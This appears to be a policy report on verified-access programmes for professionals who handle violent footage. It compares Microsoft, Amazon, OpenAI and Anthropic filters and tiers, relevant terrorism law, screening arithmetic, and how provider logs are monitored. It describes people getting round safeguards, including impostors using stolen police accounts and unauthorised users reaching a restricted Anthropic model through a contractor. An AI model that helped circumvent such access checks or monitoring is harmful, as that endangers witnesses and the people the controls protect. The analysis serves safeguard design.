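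Developers should also keep this limit out of any policy that a customer can edit. One of the medical policies that Song and colleagues wrote for their benchmark blocks the sexualisation of minors unless the image has a medical or educational context. They may have meant to allow anatomical pictures of children, because their category includes child nudity. But the exception as written also covers sexualised images in those contexts, so a classifier that followed the policy exactly would allow them.

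Terrorist material is different, because British and European law protect some reasons for handling it. They do so in different ways.

| Law | What it restricts | Purposes it protects | Effect of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, recording or viewing online information useful to terrorists | Journalism, academic research and other reasonable excuses | A defence to a criminal charge |
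| UK Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 | Spreading publications that encourage or assist terrorism | None by name | A limited defence for people who clearly did not endorse the material |
| EU Regulation 2021/784 | Making terrorist content available to the public online | Education, journalism, art, research and countering terrorism | The material does not count as terrorist content |

The EU regulation, which has applied since June 2022, lets authorities order a website to remove terrorist content within an hour. Its exemption depends on the true purpose of publication, which authorities have to assess. A human rights group that posts an execution video as evidence could qualify without employing a journalist or an academic.

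Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 applies even to someone who only views material in private. Parliament added an express protection for journalists and academics in 2019. If defendants produce enough evidence that they were doing journalism or academic research, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This protects them strongly in court but may not prevent an arrest. Human rights investigators outside universities would have to argue that their work is journalism or that they have another reasonable excuse.

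The market clip would probably fall outside section 58, because the courts limit the offence to information that gives terrorists practical help, such as bomb-making instructions. A militia's propaganda film, however, might contain a massacre and a lesson in making explosives. OpenAI's leniency about supplied material might allow a full transcript, but section 58 also covers making a record of such information, and a transcript is a new record. A safer default would be to transcribe the threats and orders, note that from 12:10 to 14:30 the speaker explains how to build a device, and leave out the steps.

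## Which verified-access programmes exist, and how do they check applicants?

Even with good defaults, a content filter can reject a pathologist's photographs before they reach the model that would have described them. Verified-use tiers give such professionals another way to get access, though most of the tiers that AI companies run in 2026 are for computer security and biology. The closest match for disturbing footage is Microsoft's process for approving Azure cloud customers who want to switch off the violence filter.

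### What Microsoft's filter blocks

Microsoft's filters sort text and images into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rate each item as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting blocks anything users send or the model returns that is rated medium or high. Any customer can raise the threshold to block only high-severity material, but switching the filter off requires approval.

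The table applies these settings to Microsoft's examples of violence in images.

| Severity | Examples | Default setting | Loosest setting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wounds, scars and surgical treatment; damaged objects | Passes | Passes |
| Low | Light injuries; weapons on display; death in historical, educational or funeral settings | Passes | Passes |
| Medium | Autopsies; crime and death scenes; genocide in historical or educational settings | Blocked | Passes |
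| High | Graphic injuries and death; dismemberment; corpses in terrorism and war crimes | Blocked | Blocked |

A surgeon can upload a photograph of a living patient's wound under the default setting, but a pathologist needs the looser setting to upload an autopsy photograph. The looser setting may still block a close-up of the fatal injury, which could count as graphic. The self-harm category also rates autopsies as medium and suicide as high, so a pathologist examining a possible suicide may have to relax two filters.

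Historical context lowers the rating for film of a massacre, but only to medium, so the default setting would still block an archivist's upload. War-crimes investigators are worse off, because the frames of the market clip that show the bodies would probably rate as high, and no setting open to an ordinary customer would let them through. The "war crime" rating also depends on a classifier recognising a war crime from a picture, when the investigator is still trying to establish whether one took place.

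In its definitions for text, Microsoft treats violent terms as safe in contexts such as history, journalism and medicine, but lists neutral references to the Holocaust and to known mass shootings as medium severity. The output filter could therefore block a model's accurate description of a photograph. But customers can set separate thresholds for uploads and answers, so a newsroom could let a model view autopsy photographs without letting it generate similar images.

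Microsoft's labels could lead a customer to choose the wrong setting. A "low" threshold is the strictest, because it blocks everything of low severity or above, but Microsoft's definitions page calls it the least restrictive. The forensic engineering firm whose forklift searches failed had set every category to "LOW", according to JDA. If "LOW" meant the low threshold, the firm had chosen the strictest setting and could have loosened it without approval, but it may have meant a low level of blocking. The Microsoft moderator who replied didn't raise the question.

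### Getting Microsoft's approval

Approved customers can turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. The labelling option would suit an archive, because before opening any segment of the market clip, staff would know whether it was likely to show bodies.

Microsoft considers applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or belonging to an eligible programme. According to its documentation from late 2025, it was not possible to become a managed customer. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes a start-up whose work involves sensitive material. The company had already set its filters to block only high-severity content, but they still stopped a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk. Microsoft rejected the company's application for looser filters with the reason "Unmanaged", and told it that applications for managed status were closed.

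Microsoft therefore checks an applicant's commercial relationship with the company before considering its purpose. A small human rights group could fail this first check however good its reasons, while a large company with an account manager would have its reasons considered. The moderator told the engineering firm that there was no public application form. Microsoft's documentation links to one, but only eligible customers can use it.

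Microsoft still monitors accounts after loosening their filters. Automated systems look for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. According to Microsoft, an AI model normally does the review, and authorised employees take part when necessary. Customers can apply separately for modified monitoring, which ends human review and the related storage, though automated checks may continue. An investigator with footage of a sexual assault might value this approval more than the one for looser filters, since it would keep Microsoft's employees from seeing the survivor.

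When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, so an archive could explain why it uploaded hundreds of pictures of corpses. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat has a simpler system, in which the customer's administrator decides which staff may turn off the text filters. Microsoft's user guidance lists content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review as example uses. The setting also works in Microsoft's agents, and the filters come back on with each new conversation. An employer usually knows what its staff do, so it can check their purpose more easily than Microsoft can. But the setting doesn't affect images, so it wouldn't help anyone upload the violent frames of the market clip.

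### Amazon lets the customer decide

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, has no comparable approval step for its image filter. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* says customers can set the strength for each category to none, low, medium or high. When a customer creates a set of filters, text filtering is on by default, but the customer has to switch on image filtering. A newspaper that kept the defaults would therefore have no image filtering on Bedrock, but would get Microsoft's medium threshold on Azure.

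Microsoft's threshold depends on how severe the content is, while Amazon's depends on how confident the classifier is that the content belongs to a harmful category. Amazon defines violence as glorifying or threatening injury, and includes pictures of weapons where there is an intent to harm. A body on a mortuary table does not obviously fit this definition, though a written definition is only a rough guide to how a classifier behaves.

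Amazon's filter accepts still images but not video. Each request can include at most 20 images, so an archive would need nine requests to check one frame from each second of the market clip. At the limit of 25 images per second, this would take at least seven seconds.

A small archive can start work on Bedrock immediately, without proving that it is legitimate. But a company that builds a public app and forgets to turn on the image filter is not checked either. The model's own refusals remain in place even when the filter is off.

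### OpenAI's checks for biology

Biology programmes have a different purpose. Developers restrict some biological help because the same answer could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use its main models for biology research. OpenAI separately offers GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for advanced life sciences work.

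Applicants have to show who they are, which organisation they belong to and that they are authorised to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards. Approval covers only the biology work described in the application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

In the contract, applicants also confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for misuse by their own staff. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the customer agrees to cover certain costs if misuse leads to a third-party claim.

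OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a related scheme for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. After approval, the models may give more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses. They still block help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

A university hospital could probably meet these conditions, but a freelance journalist couldn't because the form requires an organisation, and a three-person archive might struggle to run an insider-threat programme. The conditions make more sense when a stolen account could help someone grow a dangerous virus than when it could produce a description of a bullet wound.

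### Do verified clinicians get different rules for graphic images?

ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Forensic pathologists are physicians, so they should be eligible. However, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the launch features and gives no sign that they include looser safeguards for graphic images such as autopsy photographs.

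Clinicians get a search tool for medical sources, reusable instructions for tasks such as referral letters, and credit towards their continuing education. Some account holders can also sign an agreement that lets them handle patient records under HIPAA. Before the launch, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. Those conversations covered clinical care, documentation and research, so the figure is weak evidence of how the product would respond to a photograph of a dismembered body.

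Anthropic has helped clinicians without verifying them. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model, its biology classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, whether they came from doctors, students or people trying to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model.

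The change gave clinicians more help with lab results and other clinical work without requiring proof that they were doctors. Fable 5 still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and drug development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in those fields access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Analysing a gunshot wound doesn't require that kind of biological knowledge, so a pathologist would have little reason to join.

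### Anthropic's cyber tiers

Anthropic publishes far more detail about how it checks computer security workers. By May 2025, it was exempting some users from certain classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the current system in October, which replaced a single level of access with three tiers. The most capable model, Mythos 5.2, is available only through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so approved users can get a stronger model as well as fewer blocks.

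The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attacking systems with their owners' permission | 75 | Two weeks |
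| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by using more than a password to sign in.

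Red Team Access requires evidence of expertise too. An established testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without those can show that it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers, and has a recent client reference, contract or report with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers documents that it can check with whoever issued them, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Specialized Access adds an in-depth review conducted with the US government.

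The alternative route helps people in professions without licences. Investigators have no equivalent of a medical register, but they could point to published investigations or a letter from an organisation that had used their work. A two-day target would still be too slow for the editor who receives the market clip an hour before a broadcast, unless the newsroom had already joined.

By default, members can use the programme only on their own organisation's systems. A firm that wants to work for clients needs separate approval. In the simplest arrangement, its staff use Claude and the client receives only a finished report. This resembles the settlement over Dale Earnhardt's autopsy photographs, in which the newspaper got an expert's findings but not the pictures.

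Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default people can review the automated flags. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so customers there need an exemption to use Anthropic's cyber programme, although they can set Amazon's image filter freely.

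Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants keep their existing access and can reapply after seven days.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both tests would cause problems for people who work with disturbing footage. The investigators who most need help may work under the government that carried out the strike they are investigating, and it could force them to hand over their access. A group that collects evidence for prosecutors could look like a supplier to law enforcement.

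### A looser filter and a different rule

Membership of the cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the rest of Anthropic's Usage Policy still bars a member from asking Claude to identify a stranger from a photograph or produce an explicit description of a filmed rape. A war-crimes investigator who needs that description would need an exception to the policy itself, because loosening a filter doesn't change what the policy allows.

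As of late 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed the company to adjust its restrictions in contracts with selected government bodies, for example to permit lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic considered each body's legal powers, its safeguards, and how much independent and democratic oversight it had. The exceptions covered only models that Anthropic rated as lower risk, and the bans on domestic surveillance and censorship still applied.

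A public prosecutor might conceivably negotiate an exception of this kind, but a human rights group isn't a government body, even when it needs to record the same evidence. None of the company programmes described here is meant for journalists, archivists or human rights investigators. Microsoft's Copilot setting comes closest, because an employer could decide that such work counts as an investigation.

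### Three models from public law

European and British lawmakers have dealt with similar problems by giving some people special rights or permissions. None of their schemes loosens a chatbot's safeguards, but each divides the work of checking applicants differently.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act lets news organisations declare their status to very large online platforms. A media provider must state, among other things, that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and that people review any AI-generated content it publishes. The platform decides whether to accept the declaration and can consult a national regulator if it has reasonable doubts about the provider's oversight.

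In return, a platform that wants to remove or restrict the provider's content for breaking the platform's own terms must first explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. Exceptions cover illegal content and some measures to protect children or reduce wider risks. The rule has applied since 8 August 2025. It would help a broadcaster that posted the market clip, but not the bystander who filmed it, since a private individual isn't a media provider.

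A declaration is quick because the applicant supplies the first evidence and the platform investigates only when something looks wrong. It also suits journalism better than a government licence, which a government could use to exclude its critics. But a dishonest outlet can make the same declaration, so the platform or regulator has to be willing to challenge it.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who want a large platform's internal data apply to a national regulator, which makes the decision instead of the company. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data, and show why they need it to study risks to the public in the EU. They must also publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data. If an investigation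 later finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, the regulator can end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The Act also gives qualifying researchers outside universities, including some at non-profit groups, a separate route to data that is already public. Article 40 is attractive for work on disturbing footage, since a company can't reject an application just because the applicant isn't an important customer or plans to criticise it. But the rules require a project plan and a research purpose, so they would suit an archive studying years of removed videos better than an editor on deadline.

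In the UK, a developer that tests whether its image generator will produce child sexual abuse material risks committing a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The proposal also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

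The government put the power to authorise testing into its Crime and Policing Bill and left the conditions to later rules. It said it would bring in experts to help prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The authorisation would let testers check a safeguard but not collect illegal images for other research. It would not protect a news editor or investigator who came across child abuse material in an archive.

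### Why footage is different from dangerous knowledge

Anthropic restricts biology because it found in testing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Withholding an answer can therefore prevent harm. Refusing to describe the market clip doesn't prevent harm in this way, because the user already has the clip.

Professionals who work with disturbing footage also often face a different obstacle, a filter that rejects their images. OpenAI's biology programme allows more detailed answers, which would not help a pathologist with this problem.

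Monitoring a footage programme would also create different privacy risks. A cyber programme's records may contain sensitive code and details of an organisation's weaknesses, while a footage programme's would contain bystanders' faces, the voices of people who fear reprisals, and possibly assaults that the survivors don't know anyone filmed. Keeping these records for human review might help to catch a dishonest member, but it would create another collection of the material that investigators try to restrict. Anthropic plans to offer some organisations storage under their own control, which would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide who may look at the flags.

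The Fable 5 update is a better precedent than the cyber tiers for descriptions, transcripts and blurring, because it made the classifier flag fewer harmless questions and didn't require users to show credentials. A developer could likewise stop treating every autopsy photograph as harmful.

A verified-access tier is more useful for requests to identify a witness or locate where someone filmed. These requests are closer to the biology case, since refusing can prevent harm but a legitimate investigator may still need the answer. The checks would have to be different, though, because a passport and a company registration number show that an applicant exists, but not whether the applicant wants to protect the witness or silence them.

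## What risks would a verified tier for disturbing footage bring?

A verified-use tier would admit people largely based on who they are and where they work. A case from Los Angeles County shows that these facts reveal little about what people will do with pictures of the dead.

### The Kobe Bryant photographs

The basketball player Kobe Bryant, his 13-year-old daughter Gianna, and seven other people died in a helicopter crash near Los Angeles in January 2020. Sheriff's deputies and firefighters photographed the bodies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury orders L.A. County to pay $31 million* (2022), one deputy later showed pictures to a bartender, and firefighters and their spouses looked at some during an awards gala.

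Bryant's widow, Vanessa, sued the county, as did Chris Chester, whose wife and daughter died in the crash. The county's lawyers replied that first responders had good reasons to take photographs, such as working out the size of the crash site, and that none of the photographs had appeared online or in the media. In August 2022 a federal jury awarded Bryant $16 million and Chester $15 million. Bryant's award later fell to $15 million because of a clerical error, BuzzFeed News reported. In 2023 the county settled with her and her surviving daughters for $28.5 million according to Fortune (2023), or $28.85 million according to WRAL's *Bryant's Widow Settles Suit Over Crash Photos for $28.85 Million*. Both totals include her $15 million award.

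The jury compensated the families for their distress even though the pictures had never become public, so a developer that counted only published leaks would miss much of the harm. The jury also found that deputies had a long-standing practice of sharing images of the dead for no legitimate reason, and that neither the sheriff's nor the fire department had adequate policies and training. The county was slow to investigate, and by the time it hired a firm to examine employees' devices, most of the deputies involved had new phones.

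A member of a footage tier could behave much like those deputies, for example by asking a model to find an archive's most gruesome moments to amuse colleagues. But the deputies didn't need AI, and anyone who already has a clip can share it from a phone. A tier gives insiders more power mainly when the model supplies something they lacked, such as the name of a witness. A tier could also make insiders easier to catch, because a company can log every request to a model, while Los Angeles County had to reconstruct events from testimony and whatever devices were left.

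### Stolen and false credentials

Impostors can avoid the checks by using the account of someone who passed them. Technology companies already face this problem with police requests. American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a user's data, but in an emergency they can ask a company directly. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were using compromised government email accounts to send fraudulent emergency requests.

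Kodex screens police requests for technology companies. In one year, 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed (30%) failed a second check, and it suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users (Krebs on Security, 2024). A failed check doesn't prove fraud, since an honest officer may make a mistake, but the rate is high for requests that supposedly come from the police. The digital rights group EFF describes a company that gave a victim's data to an impostor posing as an officer who did not exist. TechSpot reported that impostors were still succeeding in late 2025.

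One criminal case resembles what could happen with a verified footage tier. Two members of a group that extorted people by threatening to publish their personal details used a police officer's stolen password to enter a restricted federal database, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Plead Guilty to Computer Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft*. One of them then threatened to harm a victim's family. SecurityWeek reported prosecutors' claim that the other had also used a Bangladeshi police official's email account to try to buy facial recognition from a company that doesn't serve the public. A footage tier that matched faces would attract the same kind of buyer. A court sentenced the men to 27 and 25 months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Men Who Hacked Law Enforcement Database for Doxing Sentenced to Prison*.

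Outsiders have also got into a restricted AI programme. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. They got in partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the security executive David Lindner, who thought a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people across those companies probably had access. A broadcaster might likewise count as one member of a footage tier but give accounts to 500 employees and contractors.

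Careful checks stop some impostors. PayPal refused a fraudulent request that included a case number and a legal code, and Kodex pools information so that a fake request to one company is less likely to work at the next. But checks take time, so companies relax them for emergency requests, when someone may die during a delay. An editor who needs access before a broadcast would press for relaxed checks too.

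### How many misusers are too many?

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 200 of them intend misuse. If screening stops 90% of the misusers but wrongly rejects 8% of everyone else, it would admit 20 misusers and turn away 784 legitimate applicants.

| | Applied | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Genuine users | 9,800 | 9,016 | 784 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,036 | 964 |

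Only about one member in 450 is a misuser, but about four-fifths of rejected applicants are genuine. Misusers are so rare among applicants that wrongly rejecting even a small share of genuine people produces more wrongful rejections than correct ones.

Whether 20 misusers are acceptable depends on how much harm each can do. Count the average benefit to a genuine member as 1, and call the average harm from one misuser H, measured in the same units:

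net benefit = 9,016 − 20H

The tier does more good than harm as long as H is below about 451. Admitting everyone without screening would give a net benefit of 9,800 − 200H, which is better only if H is below about 4.4. If the developer screened more strictly, stopping 95% of misusers but rejecting 25% of genuine applicants, the net benefit would be 7,350 − 10H.

| Harm from one misuser (H) | Admit everyone | Original screening | Stricter screening | Best choice |
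|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,400 | 8,976 | 7,330 | Admit everyone |
| 50 | −200 | 8,016 | 6,850 | Original screening |
| 300 | −50,200 | 3,016 | 4,350 | Stricter screening |
| 1,000 | −190,200 | −10,984 | −2,650 | No tier |

A neutral description of the wounds in the market clip belongs near the top of this table, and the names of the people who saw the strike belong near the bottom. If one unit is a day of an archivist's time, an H of 1,000 is about four years of work, and most people would consider the murder of a witness a much greater loss. The benefit can also be far larger than a day saved, since finding a witness might help to convict a commander. The decision depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, and could easily differ between descriptions and face matching.

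The example also assumes that people apply only once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days. If each misuser applied up to three times, with a 10% chance of approval each time, about 54 would get in. The number should be lower if reviewers compare new applications with old ones.

Nobody knows what share of applicants would intend misuse, but it might be well above 2% if the tier let users identify strangers. If it were 30%, the share of emergency requests that failed Kodex's second check, the original screening would admit 300 misusers and 6,440 genuine users. The tier would then do more harm than good if H were above about 21.

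### Freelancers, exiles and small archives

Wrongful rejections would probably affect some groups of applicants more than others. If 1,000 of the 9,800 genuine applicants were freelancers, exiled reporters or staff of very small archives, and screening rejected half of them, this group would account for 500 of the 784 wrongful rejections. The error rate for everyone else would be only about 3%. A developer that looked only at the 8% average might not notice the difference.

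Microsoft's rule that only managed customers and members of eligible programmes may apply for looser filters has this kind of effect. *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access* (van Halen, 2025) describes a service for research into crimes and cold cases that was preparing the public files on Jeffrey Epstein for journalists and researchers. The service still had problems with its filters set to what van Halen called the lowest level, so van Halen asked how to get permission to remove the filters.

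Freelancers can offer published work as evidence, but those who report from dangerous places sometimes publish without their names. To prove that an article is theirs, they would have to give a technology company the name they had left out of it.

The government that exiled reporters fled may refuse to renew their passports and may have outlawed their employers. In January 2023 Russia declared Meduza, a Russian-language news site based in Latvia, an "undesirable organisation", so people who work with it risk prosecution. A background check that treated legal trouble at home as a warning sign would reject Meduza's journalists for their work.

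Government press cards are easy to verify, but a developer that required them in Belarus would exclude many independent reporters and admit employees of state media, some of whom might identify witnesses for the security services. Reporters for foreign media there need accreditation from the foreign ministry, and courts have fined journalists who worked without it for Belsat, a Polish-funded channel.

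The developer's own government can also decide who gets access. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said it should not become the norm. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the government's programme for trusted partners.

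The government's concern was hacking, and more than 100 security experts objected to the ban on foreign nationals (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). But a similar order could cover a footage tier on an American model. A Syrian reporter in Berlin could then lose access overnight because of nationality, whatever the developer thought of the reporter's work.

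Members can also lose access by mistake. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3% of appeals. The figures cover every kind of account and don't show how many bans were mistaken, but an investigator who lost access in the middle of a case couldn't count on getting it back.

A verified tier could leave the people it excludes worse off than they are today, because they compete with the people it admits. If a large broadcaster can search 10,000 clips in an afternoon and a freelancer can't, people with footage have a reason to take it to the broadcaster, including footage that embarrasses the broadcaster's own government. One could still argue that a tier which helps 9,016 people shouldn't wait until it can help everyone, and this is a good argument for starting with imperfect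 checks, provided the default rules stay as they are.

### Logs that catch misusers can expose sources

A single request often doesn't reveal that someone is tracking a bystander. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that sophisticated misuse in general can spread across many sessions and accounts, so a company has to store data to detect it. Anthropic has also seen people misuse credentials stolen from its business customers, and this is hard to spot without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Logging is therefore one of the main defences against both dishonest insiders and impostors.

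But those logs could contain both the footage and the investigator's questions about who saw what, so an army hunting for witnesses might learn more from the logs than from the video. A court could order the provider to hand them over, and a criminal posing as a police officer could try to obtain them with a fake emergency request.

Providers handle this conflict differently. The table is based on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Microsoft's privacy terms for Azure.

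| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for 30 days, or longer if flagged | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
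| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of a problem |
| Microsoft's default monitoring | In a Microsoft store, if selected for human review | Authorised employees, who are in Europe for services deployed there |
| Microsoft's modified monitoring | No store for human review | Nobody at Microsoft, though software may still check it |

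Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, reviewers can't hide their access, because a tamper-proof log records it. But Anthropic may keep flagged conversations longer than 30 days. If violent footage triggers more flags than ordinary office work, the company could keep the most sensitive material longest.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the zero-retention system OpenAI announced in August 2026 with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. Anthropic announced its own customer-controlled option the following month. OpenAI's system and Anthropic's new option both keep the provider's staff away from the footage, which is a big improvement for anyone who has promised to protect a source.

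Customer-controlled logs suit a bank better than a three-person archive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that the customer has to provide the staff to review alerts. In a tiny organisation, the person who reviews an alert may be the one who caused it. In a large one, the reviewers may also be involved in the misuse, as they could have been in a sheriff's department where deputies had long shared pictures of the dead. Small groups may not get the option, since Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

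OpenAI's approach lets the company act against a dishonest customer without reading anything. But a signal that someone is identifying private individuals would look the same whether the customer was a war-crimes investigator or an agent of the army. An investigator who was wrongly flagged might have to show OpenAI the material that the system was meant to protect.

More privacy can also make abuse harder to detect. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the content. If its software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask a customer with modified monitoring to accept human review again. An archive that holds footage of killings could receive this request because of the footage it most wanted to keep private.

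A journalist cannot promise a source complete confidentiality under any of these arrangements. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires it to report such material. If the systems mistakenly flagged the wounded child, a reviewer could see a frame from the market clip.

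### When the purpose expands

Customers find new uses for a tool, and each new review costs the provider money. Microsoft used to make Azure OpenAI customers reapply for each new use. It later let existing customers attest to new uses themselves, and most of the models no longer require a registration form. This may have been sensible for general-purpose models, since most new uses of a chatbot are harmless.

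The same change would be riskier in a footage tier. A newspaper might join to blur and describe war footage, then attest that its crime desk will use the tier to match faces at local protests. Insurers could ask to join because they study fatal accidents, and police forces could ask because they investigate murders. Each request might be reasonable, but witnesses who would talk to a human rights group might not want the police to have the same search tool.

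Holding customers to the purpose they were approved for can also delay urgent work. An archive that joined to catalogue its collection may later get an urgent court request to find every clip of one military unit. If it had to wait weeks for a new approval, the evidence could arrive after the hearing. Self-attestation, in which the customer declares the new purpose itself, avoids that delay and still creates a record of what the customer said it would do. The record is useful only if someone at the provider checks it against what the customer then does.

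### Stricter rules for everyone else

A verified tier could also make things worse for people who never apply. Once pathologists and large newsrooms have verified access, a developer would get fewer complaints about a filter that blocks every picture of a corpse, and could refer the remaining complainants to the application form. The man looking for his brother in the market clip is unlikely to apply, and may not have a job that would qualify him.

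The nearest existing example is Anthropic's pair of models from June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the widely available version, has additional safeguards, particularly for computer security and biology. Anthropic says these safeguards allow it to offer the model more broadly, so the realistic alternative to a stricter public version may have been no public version.

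This defence is much weaker for disturbing footage, because models already describe violent video for ordinary users, and a developer that reserved this for verified users would be taking it away from everyone else. A verified tier doesn't have to lead to stricter defaults, though. Anthropic runs a verification programme for life scientists, but it also rewrote its biology classifier so that it blocked far fewer harmless questions.

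### More violent footage for staff

Someone has to review the alerts that a tier produces. Suppose each of the 9,036 members in the invented example triggers one alert a week, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert. That is about 301 hours of review a week, or full-time work for eight people. Nearly all the flagged material would come from genuine members, so the reviewers would watch a great many real deaths to find very few misusers. Repeatedly watching such footage can cause secondary trauma. If customers controlled the logs, their employees would bear that risk instead of the provider's.

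Reviewers could avoid watching some of this footage by reading the request first. If a user asked a model to praise an attack, a reviewer can tell from the request alone that it breaks the rules. A suspicious face match is harder to judge without looking at the frames.

Members' staff might also see more violence. An investigator who spends most of the week searching for relevant clips might watch 20 violent ones. If a model does the searching, a manager could assign 100 in the same week. The manager could instead use the software to reduce exposure, by keeping the number at 20 and leaving more time between clips, but would have to accept a slower pace than the software allows.

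## How could wider access be designed and tested so that other users stay protected?

Many risks of a verified tier grow with the number of members and tasks it covers. A developer can keep the tier small by using other designs for tasks that don't need an identity check. The table applies four designs to the market clip.

| Design | What the professional gains | Who misses out | Where the risk goes |
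|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement for everyone | Transcripts, injury descriptions and blurred copies, without an application | Investigators who need to trace a witness or locate the camera | A mistake affects every user |
| Settings controlled by an organisation | Filters that accept the frames with bodies, and rules that suit the work | Freelancers, and the man looking for his brother | The employer has to supervise its staff |
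| Verified tier for named tasks | Face matching within a case, and the camera's position | People who can't prove who they are or what they do | Witnesses depend on the checks and the security of the logs |
| Open-weight model on local machines | Any analysis the model can do, without uploading the clip | Groups without the hardware or technical staff | The organisation has to supply most of the safeguards |

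### Better judgement for everyone

A developer would train the model to follow the defaults in the table of seven requests, and retrain any separate filter to match. Only this design helps people who never apply for anything.

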